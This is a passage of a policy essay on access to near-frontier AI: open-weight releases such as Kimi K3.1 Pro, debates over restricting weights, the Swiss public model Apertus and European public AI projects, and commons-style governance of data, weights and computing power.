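The last figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in which the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI published the analysis before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, so the gap in hacking ability may have narrowed since.

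The gap between K3.1 Pro and closed models varies widely by task, which an average can hide. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reports 65.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro and 66.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, points to much weaker results elsewhere in Moonshot's figures. K3.1 Pro scored 39.4 on a set of very hard questions, against 65.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 31.5 on a test of rebuilding whole programs, against 65.0 for a closed model. K3.1 Pro may therefore serve a company that needs routine coding almost as well as a closed model would, but it may be a much worse choice for a research laboratory.

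Cloutier and colleagues add that every test reflects the time when it was made, so one fixed set of tests compares models from different years poorly. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, so the gap between the models anyone can download and those the leading developers can use is larger than any figure in the table.

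### The argument for restriction

People who want to limit open-weight release of the most capable models usually rely on three premises:

1. Publishing the weights of such a model adds a serious risk of harm.
2. Nobody can reverse the release.
3. Users can remove the safeguards.
4. Therefore developers should not publish the weights unless they can first show that the risk is acceptable.

The dispute over the first premise is about marginal risk, which is how much danger the release adds. An attacker who cannot get K3.1 Pro may use another open model, trick a closed one or manage without AI. Other defences also remain. AI Frontiers mentions banks that block suspicious payments, security firms that repair flaws, and suppliers that control the ingredients of dangerous weapons. In August 2025 it judged that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages".

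That judgment is out of date for hacking, given what Mythos and K3.1 Pro can do. But their abilities do not settle the marginal risk of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot reports that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, had already scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. K3.1 Pro scored lower, though it would have beaten V4.1-Flash without the cuts to its training data. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and by that standard it succeeded.

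This standard is flawed because it depends on what other developers have already released. If each developer may match the most dangerous open model available, one careless release raises the limit for everyone. A series of releases could then add a lot of risk even if each added little. Regulators would do better to compare a new model with a fixed level of danger as well as with other models.

The second premise is true, but its importance depends on the kind of harm. A model that finds flaws in today's software becomes less useful to attackers as people repair those flaws. If open models are six months behind in cybersecurity, defenders have about six months to use the best closed models first. Biology is different because nobody can patch the human body, so a model that could help somebody make a dangerous virus might be just as dangerous years later. Irreversibility also has a benefit.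 Moonshot cannot disable anyone's copy of K3, including a criminal's, so a hospital can rely on its own.

Defenders of open release can reply to the third premise that developers could keep a model from learning dangerous skills in the first place. Users can train away a refusal fairly easily, but they gain less by doing so if the model never learned the skill. Moonshot's experience supports this reply only modestly. Removing the hacking data lowered the score by 9.5 points, and the model still solved four-fifths of the tasks, probably because much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at ordinary programming. Somebody with suitable data could also teach the missing skills to a copy. Removing data may work better for narrow subjects that few ordinary users need, such as particular viruses.

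Closed models have imperfect safeguards too, but their developers can repair them for every user.

### Who should have to prove their case

AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. Otherwise, it warns, everyone will depend on a few companies for an essential technology, which it calls "digital feudalism". Its best example of this dependence is privacy. OpenAI's customers have to trust the company's promises about their data, whereas a business that runs K3 on its own computers doesn't have to send Moonshot any data.

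The article also objects to rules that seem neutral but favour closed developers. If a law makes developers liable for whatever other people do with their models, a company that can monitor its customers can comply much more easily than one that has published its weights. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licensing and export controls on frontier models. Their safety concerns may be sincere, but these rules would also protect them from free competitors.

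The best case for limits is that a developer publishing weights has to make its most important decision before much of the evidence about the model's dangers exists, because that evidence comes from watching others use it. A developer that hosts its model can instead start with loose rules and tighten them when something goes wrong. A government that waits for proof of serious harm from published weights will therefore act too late in the cases that matter most. Toh and Jain's proposal for tiered access reflects this caution, since it would let developers publish weights freely only for systems of deliberately limited ability.

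That proposal goes too far for most of what K3 does. It would take away many people's only secure access to a near-frontier model to prevent harms concentrated in a few subjects. Requiring independent tests of a model's hacking and biology skills before release would restrict access much less. AI Frontiers would accept a similar rule if necessary, with outside evaluation before release, findings shared with government testers, and a written record of the decision. If the test results were unclear, AI Frontiers would release the model, while supporters of limits would wait.

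National rules also have limited reach. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The ban could have stopped US companies from hosting Chinese models, but it could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing them or erased existing copies. Users may not need American hardware either, since Huawei has announced that its processors can run K3.1 Pro (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

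### Why Meta stopped giving away its best model

Meta was once the best-known supporter of open models. Its Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure when it was released in July 2024, about as close as K3.1 Pro was at its release. Meta described openness as a way to "control our own destiny", because it would not have to depend on another company's technology.

In the summer of 2025 Meta delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and suggested it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed. In 2026 it made its best model closed. Its Muse Wonder model came fourth in a November ranking based on users' votes, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), while the highest-placed Kimi model came 22nd. The best downloadable American model came from Amazon.

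Meta's stated reason was "novel safety concerns". That is plausible, since the arguments about irreversible release get stronger as models improve. Money probably mattered too. AI Frontiers points out that frontier models are extremely expensive to build, so perhaps only companies with another profitable business can afford to give them away, "and even then perhaps only for a time". Meta has such a business in advertising, but a company that spends heavily on a model as good as its rivals' has an obvious reason to sell access instead of giving the model to them.

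Meta's change of policy did not affect the models it had already released. People can still run Llama 3.1 and the many models built from it, whereas OpenAI's customers will not be able to use GPT-5 after December 11. But they can no longer expect a successor. A company that had planned its products around free models from Meta now has to switch to another developer's models or accept that the ones it has will fall behind.

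Other developers have taken Meta's place in releasing open weights, but they can stop too. Moonshot released K3 when it lacked the computing power to serve all its customers, and it had already tightened its licence. If it could serve everyone itself, it would have less reason to let other companies sell its next model.

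## Apertus and other publicly funded models

Meta and Moonshot published their best models while it suited their business, and Meta has already stopped. A public institution doesn't have to recover its costs by selling access, so it may be able to offer more dependable access. Apertus is one of the most complete attempts to do this so far. Swiss public institutions released the first version in September 2025, and anyone can download it, alter it and inspect its training data.

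### How Swiss institutions built it

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. Their joint programme, the Swiss AI Initiative, began in December 2023 with more than 10 million processor hours on the centre's supercomputer, Alps, and about 20 million Swiss francs from the ETH Domain, the group of federal research institutions that includes both universities.

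Apertus comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues report in *Apertus* that the training data came to 15 trillion tokens in roughly 1,800 languages, and that about 40 per cent of it was not in English. The team used only openly available data and filtered out toxic and personal material. They also honoured robots.txt files, which many website owners use to tell automated collectors to keep out, even for pages collected before the owner objected.

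The team also tried to stop the model from memorising its sources. It used the "Goldfish" method, which does not train the model to predict some of the tokens in each text. This leaves gaps in any passage the model might otherwise learn word for word.

These rules have a drawback. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that a truly open developer has to give up some data, which affects performance (Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Teo's team chose Apertus anyway because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data a model was trained on.

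The Swiss team published the weights, datasets, source code, training logs and copies of the model saved partway through training. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use without Moonshot's conditions for large companies. Another university with enough computing power could repeat the whole training process, which is impossible with Kimi K3.

### Who decides on changes

Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich lead the project, according to CSCS (2026). They and their colleagues decide what goes into each official version. A published charter sets out the values the model should follow, so outsiders can at least compare its answers with those values.

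Swiss taxpayers have no direct vote on Apertus. The government appoints the board that oversees the ETH Domain, the board distributes money, and the researchers make the technical decisions. This democratic control is weak, but users don't depend on it much because anyone who dislikes a new version can keep the old one or make their own. Swissinfo reports that people have already made more than a hundred derivative versions.

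### How people outside Switzerland use it

Most people have neither the hardware nor the skill to run a model. The larger Apertus model takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 35 gigabytes at four. The four-bit version fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor, while K3 needs twenty of them, but a typical household doesn't have even one.

The Public AI Inference Utility is meant to fill this gap. "Inference" means running a finished model to get answers. The utility is a nonprofit service with a chat website for the public and an API for programmers. It is the official international provider of Apertus. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) says that people can chat with the smaller model without logging in. Swiss academics have a separate API from CSCS.

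When the utility launched in 2025, it ran on computing time donated by public and private partners, and its operators hoped that governments would eventually provide steadier support. A service that depends on donations can run short of capacity when people most need an alternative. Like any other host of an open-weight model, the utility can refuse users but can't stop them from using the model elsewhere. A government that relies on Apertus, for example, could pay for its own servers.

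### The record after one year

Some early users called Apertus "unusable" and complained that it got basic questions wrong. A year later, Swissinfo reported more than four million downloads from Hugging Face. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an organisation may download a model many times or never run its copy. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments, which is a more cautious measure.

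The best of these involve languages and sensitive documents. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in several languages and can now translate them without sending them to a commercial provider. Journalists at Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, run the model on their own equipment to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

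In the developers' tests, the original 70-billion-parameter Apertus model averaged 67.5 per cent on six fairly simple tests of language and common sense before its final training. This was slightly above Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (67.3) and below Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (69.8). In their tests of programming, mathematics and reasoning, it was well behind open-weight models of similar size.

The team released Apertus 1.5 on July 24, 2026. It trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller one on another 4 trillion. Both models can now interpret images and reason before they answer, and they can handle 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. Public AI promised that a technical report with benchmark results would follow within weeks.

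The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. It found that version 1.5 gave more useful answers than the earlier version and more often indicated when it lacked information. But Apertus still trailed commercial models on Liip's most important criterion, whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip had not used Apertus for any client. Some of the errors had causes outside the model. In one case, the tool gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population partly because its search software had picked an outdated source.

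### How far Apertus is from the frontier

A common rule of thumb for the computing work in training is six operations per parameter per token. About two of them go into predicting the token and four into working out how to correct the weights. For the original 70-billion model, this gives:

6 × 70,000,000,000 × 15,000,000,000,000 = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The extra training for version 1.5 brings the total to about 7.1 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI has estimated the same quantity for several leading models, partly from indirect evidence:

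| Model or threshold | Training operations | Compared with the first Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (September 2025) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B (July 2026) | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| EU threshold for models presumed to pose systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 |
| xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 79 |

Apertus was therefore trained with less than a third of the computation used for a model released two and a half years earlier, and just over a hundredth of that used for one released two months earlier. The gap has probably widened since. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, estimates that the cost of developing frontier models grows 3.5-fold each year, while Apertus 1.5 added only 13 per cent to the computation used to train the original.

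Computation is only a rough guide to ability, because data and later training also matter. But Federico Magnolfi of the Swiss company Artificialy reached a similar conclusion from using the models, estimating that Apertus was around two years behind the best American models at its launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind at the start of December 2026.

Schlag says the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That is a sensible aim for 20 million francs, and Ticino's translators may never notice the difference between Apertus and a frontier model. But Apertus is not a frontier model, so it can't give the public secure access to one.

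### The argument for a public option

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued since 2023 for an "AI public option", a term borrowed from the American debate about health insurance. Under their proposal, a government would build and run its own models, and people could choose between these and private ones. In *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy* (2024), written with the lawyer Norman Eisen, they compare such a service to public roads and the post office. Everyone could use it, and private companies would have to offer something better to attract customers. Officials would also have to answer publicly for how they choose training data and decide which answers are acceptable. Companies now make these decisions in private.

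The Public AI Network's white paper *Public AI* (2024) calls for public access, public accountability and lasting public goods, so that a later owner can't simply close what taxpayers paid for. The *Public AI White Paper* (2025) from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, calls for keeping at least one fully open model close in ability to the best private ones. Apertus doesn't meet that standard.

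*If Open Source Is to Win, It Must Go Public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that publishing a model isn't enough to make it useful to most people. A free program runs on an ordinary laptop, but a large model needs expensive processors, further training and continuing supervision. Tan and colleagues therefore want public institutions to pay for running open models as well as building them. The price of the hardware for K3 supports their argument, and the Public AI Inference Utility is a small example of what they propose.

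Few countries could afford a frontier model alone. Supporters of an "Airbus for AI" want middle-sized powers to pool their money, computing power and researchers, as European governments did when they backed the aircraft maker Airbus against its American rivals. Airbus is an encouraging precedent because it eventually caught up, but it took more than thirty years from its founding in 1970 to deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a single year. Airbus could take that long because an airliner stays useful for decades, whereas a language model may be out of date within months. Airbus also sells to whoever can pay. A joint AI company run the same way would make its member countries less dependent on America without giving their citizens any right to its models.

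Instead of supplying models themselves, governments could give people a stake in AI by holding shares in private developers on the public's behalf. Communities could also gain a stake by writing the rules for models they share.

### Whether a weaker model can discipline private suppliers

Supporters often claim that a public model would improve private ones simply by existing. The claim is plausible for some work and doubtful for the rest, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a job done with a private model is worth V to a customer, the same job done with the public model is worth U, and the public model costs C to use. The customer will stay with the private supplier only if its price is no higher than

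C + (V − U)

For example, a translated document might be worth $1.00 to a user from the best private model and $0.90 from Apertus, which costs $0.20 to run. With Apertus available, the private supplier can charge at most $0.30 instead of $1.00. A difficult programming job might be worth $100 from a private model and only $5 from Apertus, at a cost of $2. The private supplier can then still charge up to $97. A public model two years behind the frontier would therefore hold down prices for routine work but have almost no effect on prices for the most advanced work.

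Even for routine work, the alternatives to Apertus include Chinese models that are much closer to the frontier. Their developers give them away, and several hosts compete to run them. If a town council can already use Kimi K3 at a low price, a weaker Swiss model will not lower the price much further. The main advantage of Apertus is that, if Moonshot follows Meta and stops publishing its models, a public programme with a long-term budget might be one of the few still releasing new ones.

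Suppliers also compete on the terms they offer, where a weak model can have more influence. A regulator can point to Apertus when a company claims that nobody can build a useful model while respecting website owners' wishes or publishing a full account of the training data. The company could fairly answer that Apertus performs worse partly because of those rules, but they would then at least be discussing how much the rules reduce performance rather than whether a useful model can follow them.

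The same reasoning applies to cut-offs, where Apertus is a useful fallback only for customers whose work it can do. Ticino can treat a private supplier's threat to withdraw its translation model as a nuisance. Windsurf could not have treated the loss of Claude that way, because Apertus is weak at the multi-step tasks that coding agents perform. When the US government took Fable offline in June 2026, customers could still use Apertus, but they also had older versions of Claude, which were probably better.

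### Current AI and the European Future AI Initiative

Two projects have more money than Apertus and use it differently. Current AI began at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Its supporters included the governments of France, Kenya, India and Chile, as well as foundations and companies. It pays for datasets, open tools and ways of holding AI developers to account, and does not aim to build a frontier model.

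The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is a research laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched it in Paris on December 2, 2026. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office, EFAI combines public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes it as non-profit. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that it will study new designs such as models of the physical world.

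| | Current AI | EFAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main activity | Funding data, tools and accountability | Researching new kinds of AI |
| Public backers | France and governments on several continents | Seven EU states, with the European Commission |
| Private backers | Foundations and companies, including Google | Private partners |
| Money | $400 million at launch, with a target of $2.5 billion over five years | Over €800 million in private money over five years, plus public computing time |
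| Benefit to the public | Free resources that others can build on | Research results, and perhaps models or new companies |

Both projects have private backers whose interests may differ from the public's. Google sells access to closed models and helps fund Current AI, whose grants could strengthen free competitors. That doesn't prove Google influences the grants, but Current AI's aim of offering an alternative to large companies would be more convincing if it didn't need their money.

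At EFAI, the division of power between states and private partners is less settled. Paperjam's *IA*, from Luxembourg, reports that each state's exact commitment is not yet fixed. The private pledges are therefore more definite than the public ones, which could give the private partners a strong position when the founders negotiate who will own the results.

Ownership matters because the laboratory may not keep what it develops. CFG describes an earlier French, German and Commission plan for a European Frontier AI Initiative, from which EFAI appears to have grown. The initiative was meant to hand over the "champions" it had nurtured once "private capital can take over". Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* also describes the new project as a way to foster European start-ups. If a start-up took over the best model, European taxpayers would have helped to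 create another private developer that could refuse them access. The founders could prevent this by requiring companies that use the laboratory's work to publish their models, or at least to serve all eligible customers on fair terms.

### Whether the money is enough

Spread evenly over five years, the €800 million in private pledges comes to €160 million a year. *Building CERN for AI*, by the think tank CFG, estimates that a joint European institution for advanced AI would need €30–35 billion in its first three years, or at least €10 billion a year. The pledges are less than a sixtieth of that annual amount, though the states' computing time will close part of the gap.

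Le Fil IA puts EFAI's computing time at 100 million processor hours a year. If Apertus's 10 million hours were used for one training run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, EFAI could do about 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations a year. Matching the computation used to train Grok 4, a model from 2025, would take eight years. This estimate is too high, because Apertus's hours also covered experiments and newer processors are several times faster. Even so, EFAI would probably have to devote all its processors to one model for a year or more, and could do little other research during that time.

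A fixed budget also covers less of the cost of a frontier model each year. If that cost keeps growing by 3.5 times a year, a frontier model that costs €100 million in the first year will cost about €15 billion to match in the fifth. CFG, citing Epoch AI, expects that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. EFAI's founders seem to be betting on new methods instead, which is reasonable for a laboratory that cannot outspend its rivals. But if EFAI succeeds, the American companies can read its published research and apply the same methods with far more computing power.

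Adapting existing open-weight models, as AI Singapore does with Apertus and others, would cost much less than building a new one. A government could train Kimi K3 further on its own languages and laws and run it on public servers. Citizens would then have secure access to a model close to the frontier, though they would still depend on Moonshot for its successor.

### Slow procurement

Public bodies are slow to buy computers and appoint managers. CFG expected the European Frontier AI Initiative to launch in the first quarter of 2026. If EFAI is the same project, it was at least eight months late. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations. Between April and November 2026, by contrast, Anthropic released its first Mythos-class model and updated it three times.

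The EU's planned "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres, show how long funding can take to arrive. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven of them. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the Commission offered up to €10 billion of public money and expected at least €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, found only about €1 billion committed. The chips will be American, so a US government could use export controls to restrict a European public model.

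CFG wants EFAI's predecessor to avoid making decisions by consensus, which has slowed earlier European ventures. A small executive team could move faster, but public institutions are often slow because they have to explain how they spend money and let others object, and supporters of a public option want that accountability. *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026), by the European digital policy group Open Future, warns that the EU already makes many of its most important AI decisions through funding programmes that are "far less transparent and harder to scrutinize than legislation". A public laboratory that copied the speed and secrecy of a private one would lose much of its claim to be public.

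### Political interference

Governments can already restrict models they don't own, as Lutnick did when he took two of Anthropic's models offline. Public ownership would also let a government replace the managers, cut the budget or press the developers to change how the model answers questions about an election.

A public laboratory could have the same protections as a public broadcaster, which can have a guaranteed budget and editors whom ministers can't dismiss. Publishing every version of a model also helps, because researchers can compare versions and see what changed. If a minister ordered a change to Apertus, thousands of people would still have the earlier version. A model that the state ran only on its own servers would offer no such protection, and its users would have to trust the government much as Claude's users have to trust Anthropic.

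Politicians could put pressure on Apertus by limiting its funding or computing time, without mentioning its answers. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about how to divide them. A climate scientist who needs the same supercomputer may reasonably object to a larger Apertus, and politicians could cite such objections.

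Europe has a further conflict of interest, because the European Commission supports EFAI while its AI Office enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. If EFAI released a risky model, the Commission would be inspecting a project it sponsors. It might also be tempted to treat EFAI's competitors more strictly. An evaluator that neither the Commission nor the member states could overrule would reduce both problems.

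### Whether a public frontier model could be open to everyone

Apertus can be free to all partly because it is weak. No version has been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and imposes extra testing and security duties. A public model as capable as Mythos would be far above that threshold, and it would be as useful as a privately owned one to somebody attacking a hospital's computers.

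Like Anthropic's managers, its managers could publish the weights, offer tiered access or keep the model inside the laboratory. CFG already leans towards restriction. It wants the Frontier AI Initiative to do "security-sensitive and dual-use work", and proposes several levels of membership for a CERN for AI so that more countries can join without gaining access to sensitive technology.

A user's nationality might matter even more to a public supplier than to a private one. At the Paris summit, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen complained that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. If Europe built a similarly powerful model, its governments might restrict access too. A hospital in Nairobi can download Apertus, but seven countries would decide whether it could use an EFAI model, and Kenyans don't vote in any of them.

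A public supplier could still treat the people it refuses better than a company does. The right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions. A legal study that CFG commissioned recommends setting up a CERN for AI as a joint undertaking, which is a type of EU body. If that body turned away a security tester, the tester could demand an explanation and possibly go to court, whereas a non-profit under private law might have no such obligations to the tester.

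Legal form may therefore affect users more than the label "public" does. A joint undertaking would have to follow EU procedures that make it slower than a private laboratory, and its safety staff would need the authority to suspend a dangerous user before any hearing. But a user who lost access could appeal to someone other than the supplier.

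## Proposals to govern AI as a commons

In a commons, the people who use a resource also make its rules. By contrast, someone who can appeal against a public supplier's decision may still have no say in the rules behind it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) presents commons governance as a third way to run AI, alongside private ownership and state control.

### Ostrom's eight principles

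In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to every herder. A herder who adds an animal gets all the benefit but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so everyone keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin concluded that outsiders had to impose a solution.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, showed that Hardin had described open access, in which anyone can use a resource and no rules limit how much they take. Many real pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems are open only to members, who agree on limits, watch one another and punish cheating. Some of these arrangements have lasted for centuries. In *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom also reported that studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world challenged the belief that governments always manage such resources better than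 users do.

In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), Ostrom separates five rights over a resource: to enter it, take things from it, manage it, exclude others and sell any of these rights. A Claude customer has something like the first two, as long as Anthropic allows it. Members of a strong commons can also manage the resource and exclude others, but many have done well without the right to sell.

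Ostrom compared commons that lasted with others that failed, and found eight principles behind the successes:

1. Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and members' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and depend on how serious the offence is.
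6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments respect the members' right to organise.
8. In large systems, small groups belong to larger bodies that handle what the small ones cannot.

Ostrom was puzzled that the first penalty for breaking a rule was often smaller than the gain from cheating. She came to see these penalties as information, because the offender learns that others have noticed and everyone else is reassured that cheats get caught.

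The principles have held up fairly well. Michael Cox reviewed 33 studies that tested them and found that 24 gave them moderate or strong support and only one gave strong evidence against them. But those studies covered forests, pastures, fisheries and irrigation, where one person's use leaves less for others.

### Data, weights and computing power

Copying a dataset takes nothing away from its other users, but the work of cleaning it, documenting it and respecting contributors' wishes is scarce. A community can therefore sensibly make rules about who does that work and who benefits. It can also exclude outsiders. Under the CARE principles for Indigenous data, for example, a people should have collective authority over data about them. Monitoring is the hard part because a community may never find out that a company has trained a model on its data.

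Weights are also easy to copy, which makes Ostrom's second principle hard to apply. A rich company can use a shared model heavily and contribute nothing. The scarce resources are the computers that run the model, the people who maintain it and the money for the next version.

Computing power is much more like Hardin's pasture. If one member uses a processor for an hour, nobody else can use it during that hour. Computing power is easier to govern than a pasture, though, because a computing centre can measure every job and refuse new ones. The same features make it easy for a company to own the processors and keep everyone else out.

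### How large AI commons have become

Garrido-Merchán classifies AI commons by what people share (data, computing power, models, energy, or knowledge such as tests and software tools) and by which of Ostrom's eight principles they follow. The categories include data cooperatives, whose members own and manage their pooled data, and federated consortia, in which hospitals train a model together without handing over patients' records. These are some of the real examples:

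| Example | What people share | How far users govern it |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | Recordings of speech in many languages | Volunteers contribute recordings, and anyone may use them |
| LAION-5B | A huge set of images paired with text | It began without the monitoring and sanctions to handle disputes over consent and harmful content |
| National AI Research Resource (US) | Computing power and data for research | Administrators decide who qualifies and how much they get |
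| EuroHPC (EU) | Publicly owned supercomputers | National centres work within a European body, but users do not run it |
| BLOOM | A language model with 176 billion parameters | The researchers who built it made decisions together |

None of these examples combines frontier scale with control by users. BLOOM, the largest model Garrido-Merchán cites, dates from 2022 and has about one-sixteenth as many parameters as Kimi K3. Its builders also relied on time that public authorities granted them on a national supercomputer. EuroHPC and the American programme have far more computing power than a volunteer project could buy, but their users have little control over it.

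Garrido-Merchán rates AI commons as weakest on graduated sanctions and on managing energy. For example, a federated consortium can usually only expel a hospital that sends corrupted updates. These ratings are the author's own judgement, and the paper calls them "a map, not a measurement".

The paper's main argument is that a commons covering only one resource is fragile. A cooperative might govern its data well and still depend on a company for processors. This argument is convincing, but there is little evidence for the further claim that commons covering several resources endure, because the AI examples are only a few years old.

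### Public utilities with computing budgets

In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) propose a public utility for AI, modelled on the electricity grid. They argue that people have a claim to use AI because models are trained on knowledge that the public produced. They also expect shortages of energy and network capacity to make companies restrict access. Their proposed right would guarantee fair access today and limit energy use for the sake of later generations.

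In one proposal, a public operator would run a shared pool of models and computers called an "inference commons". The operator would handle simple requests on small machines near the user, perhaps in a town's data centre, and send only difficult ones to large data centres. It would report publicly what resources it used and keep total energy use below a ceiling. Users' budgets would be based on energy, so a user could ask many easy questions or a few hard ones. When demand was high, the operator would rank requests by public priorities, whereas a company might serve whoever paid most.

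The forecast of demand is much too high to plan around. It is based on 1.47 billion phones simultaneously sending 60 AI requests a second each, or 88 billion requests a second in total. Prices do not yet show access shrinking either, since Fable 5.2 costs less than half as much as Mythos Preview did in April. Shortages do happen, however. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers in July, when fair rationing rules would have been useful.

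The proposal does not specify how large the budgets should be or who would set the priorities. Crowcroft and colleagues describe the operator's decisions as a form of democratic governance but give users no vote on those decisions. Unless users could change the rules, the utility would be a public service rather than a commons in Ostrom's sense.

### Sharing 10,000 processor hours

Suppose 1,000 members share 10,000 processor hours a month. A research group, which counts as one member, asks for 4,000 hours. The other 999 members ask for 8 hours each, or 7,992 in total. Requests come to 11,992 hours, which is 1,992 more than the commons has.

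| Rule | Research group | Other members | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 hours | 8 hours each, with 2 unused | The research group |
| Equal shares, with unused hours passed on | 2,008 hours | 8 hours each | The research group, though much less |
| Priority by purpose, with the group's research first | 4,000 hours | 8 hours each for 750 members, none for 249 | Members whose purposes rank lowest |
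| Majority vote, with 500 members backing the group | 4,000 hours | 8 hours each for 500 members, about 4 each for 499 | The outvoted minority |

Strictly equal shares leave 1,998 hours unused while the research group has almost nothing. Passing on the unused hours is a simple case of max-min fairness, one of the methods Crowcroft and colleagues suggest, which satisfies the smallest requests first and gives whatever remains to the largest. Nobody else loses anything, but the group can do only half its work.

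Priority by purpose suits urgent or valuable research, and governments already use it. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* directs public computing power towards the country's highest-impact research priorities and reserves some for the AI Security Institute. But someone has to rank the purposes, and the 249 members who get nothing might be hobbyists, or they might have good projects but little practice at writing applications.

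The group could win or lose a vote. If everyone voted for their own hours, the other 999 members would refuse any cut, and the group would get at most the 2,008 hours left over. But it could win by promising 500 of them their full 8 hours, since its own vote would make a majority of 501. Members might also support the research because they wanted its results. In Ostrom's experiments, people who could talk face to face overused a shared resource less than people who decided anonymously, so a meeting before the vote might change the outcome.

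Members would do better to vote on a lasting rule than on each request. They could guarantee everyone 6 hours, which would leave 4,000 for large projects to use in turn. The research group could then finish its work in one month, and each other member would give up 2 hours. In return, the group might have to publish its results or help maintain the system, which would satisfy Ostrom's second principle. A small panel could hear complaints about whose turn it was.

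Even a perfectly fair rule would not give this commons enough computing power to be a frontier developer. Its members would need over 83 years to supply the more than 10 million processor hours that the Swiss programme behind Apertus started with.

### Expelling a dangerous user

Suppose the members also run a powerful model on their processors, and one member uses it to break into hospitals' computers. The operator could cancel that member's access within minutes, but a vote of 1,000 people might take days. The members would need to let a duty officer suspend people immediately and then hear any appeal themselves.

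The officer would first have to notice the attack, which may mean reading other members' conversations, some of which will contain medical or business secrets. A farmer, by contrast, can watch a neighbour's irrigation channel without learning much about the neighbour's private life. The members would also have to check identities, or an expelled attacker could rejoin under another name.

Users of an AI commons might not monitor one another closely enough. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, examined how well Ostrom's principles fit global resources and the risks of new technologies. In a local commons, users who take too much mainly harm themselves and their neighbours, which gives users good reason to stop one another. If someone used a shared AI model to attack a hospital, the patients harmed might have no connection with the commons. Users of a fishery can also learn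 from a bad season because fish stocks usually recover, but if an AI commons helped someone make a dangerous virus, there might be no chance to correct the mistake.

Stern judged that only the first of Ostrom's eight principles, clear boundaries, does not apply to such risks. It does not apply to a downloadable model either. In her chapter, Ostrom discusses a proposal by other researchers to add that users must be able to "effectively defend the resource from outsiders". Nobody can defend published weights in this way, because an expelled member keeps a working copy and can pass it on.

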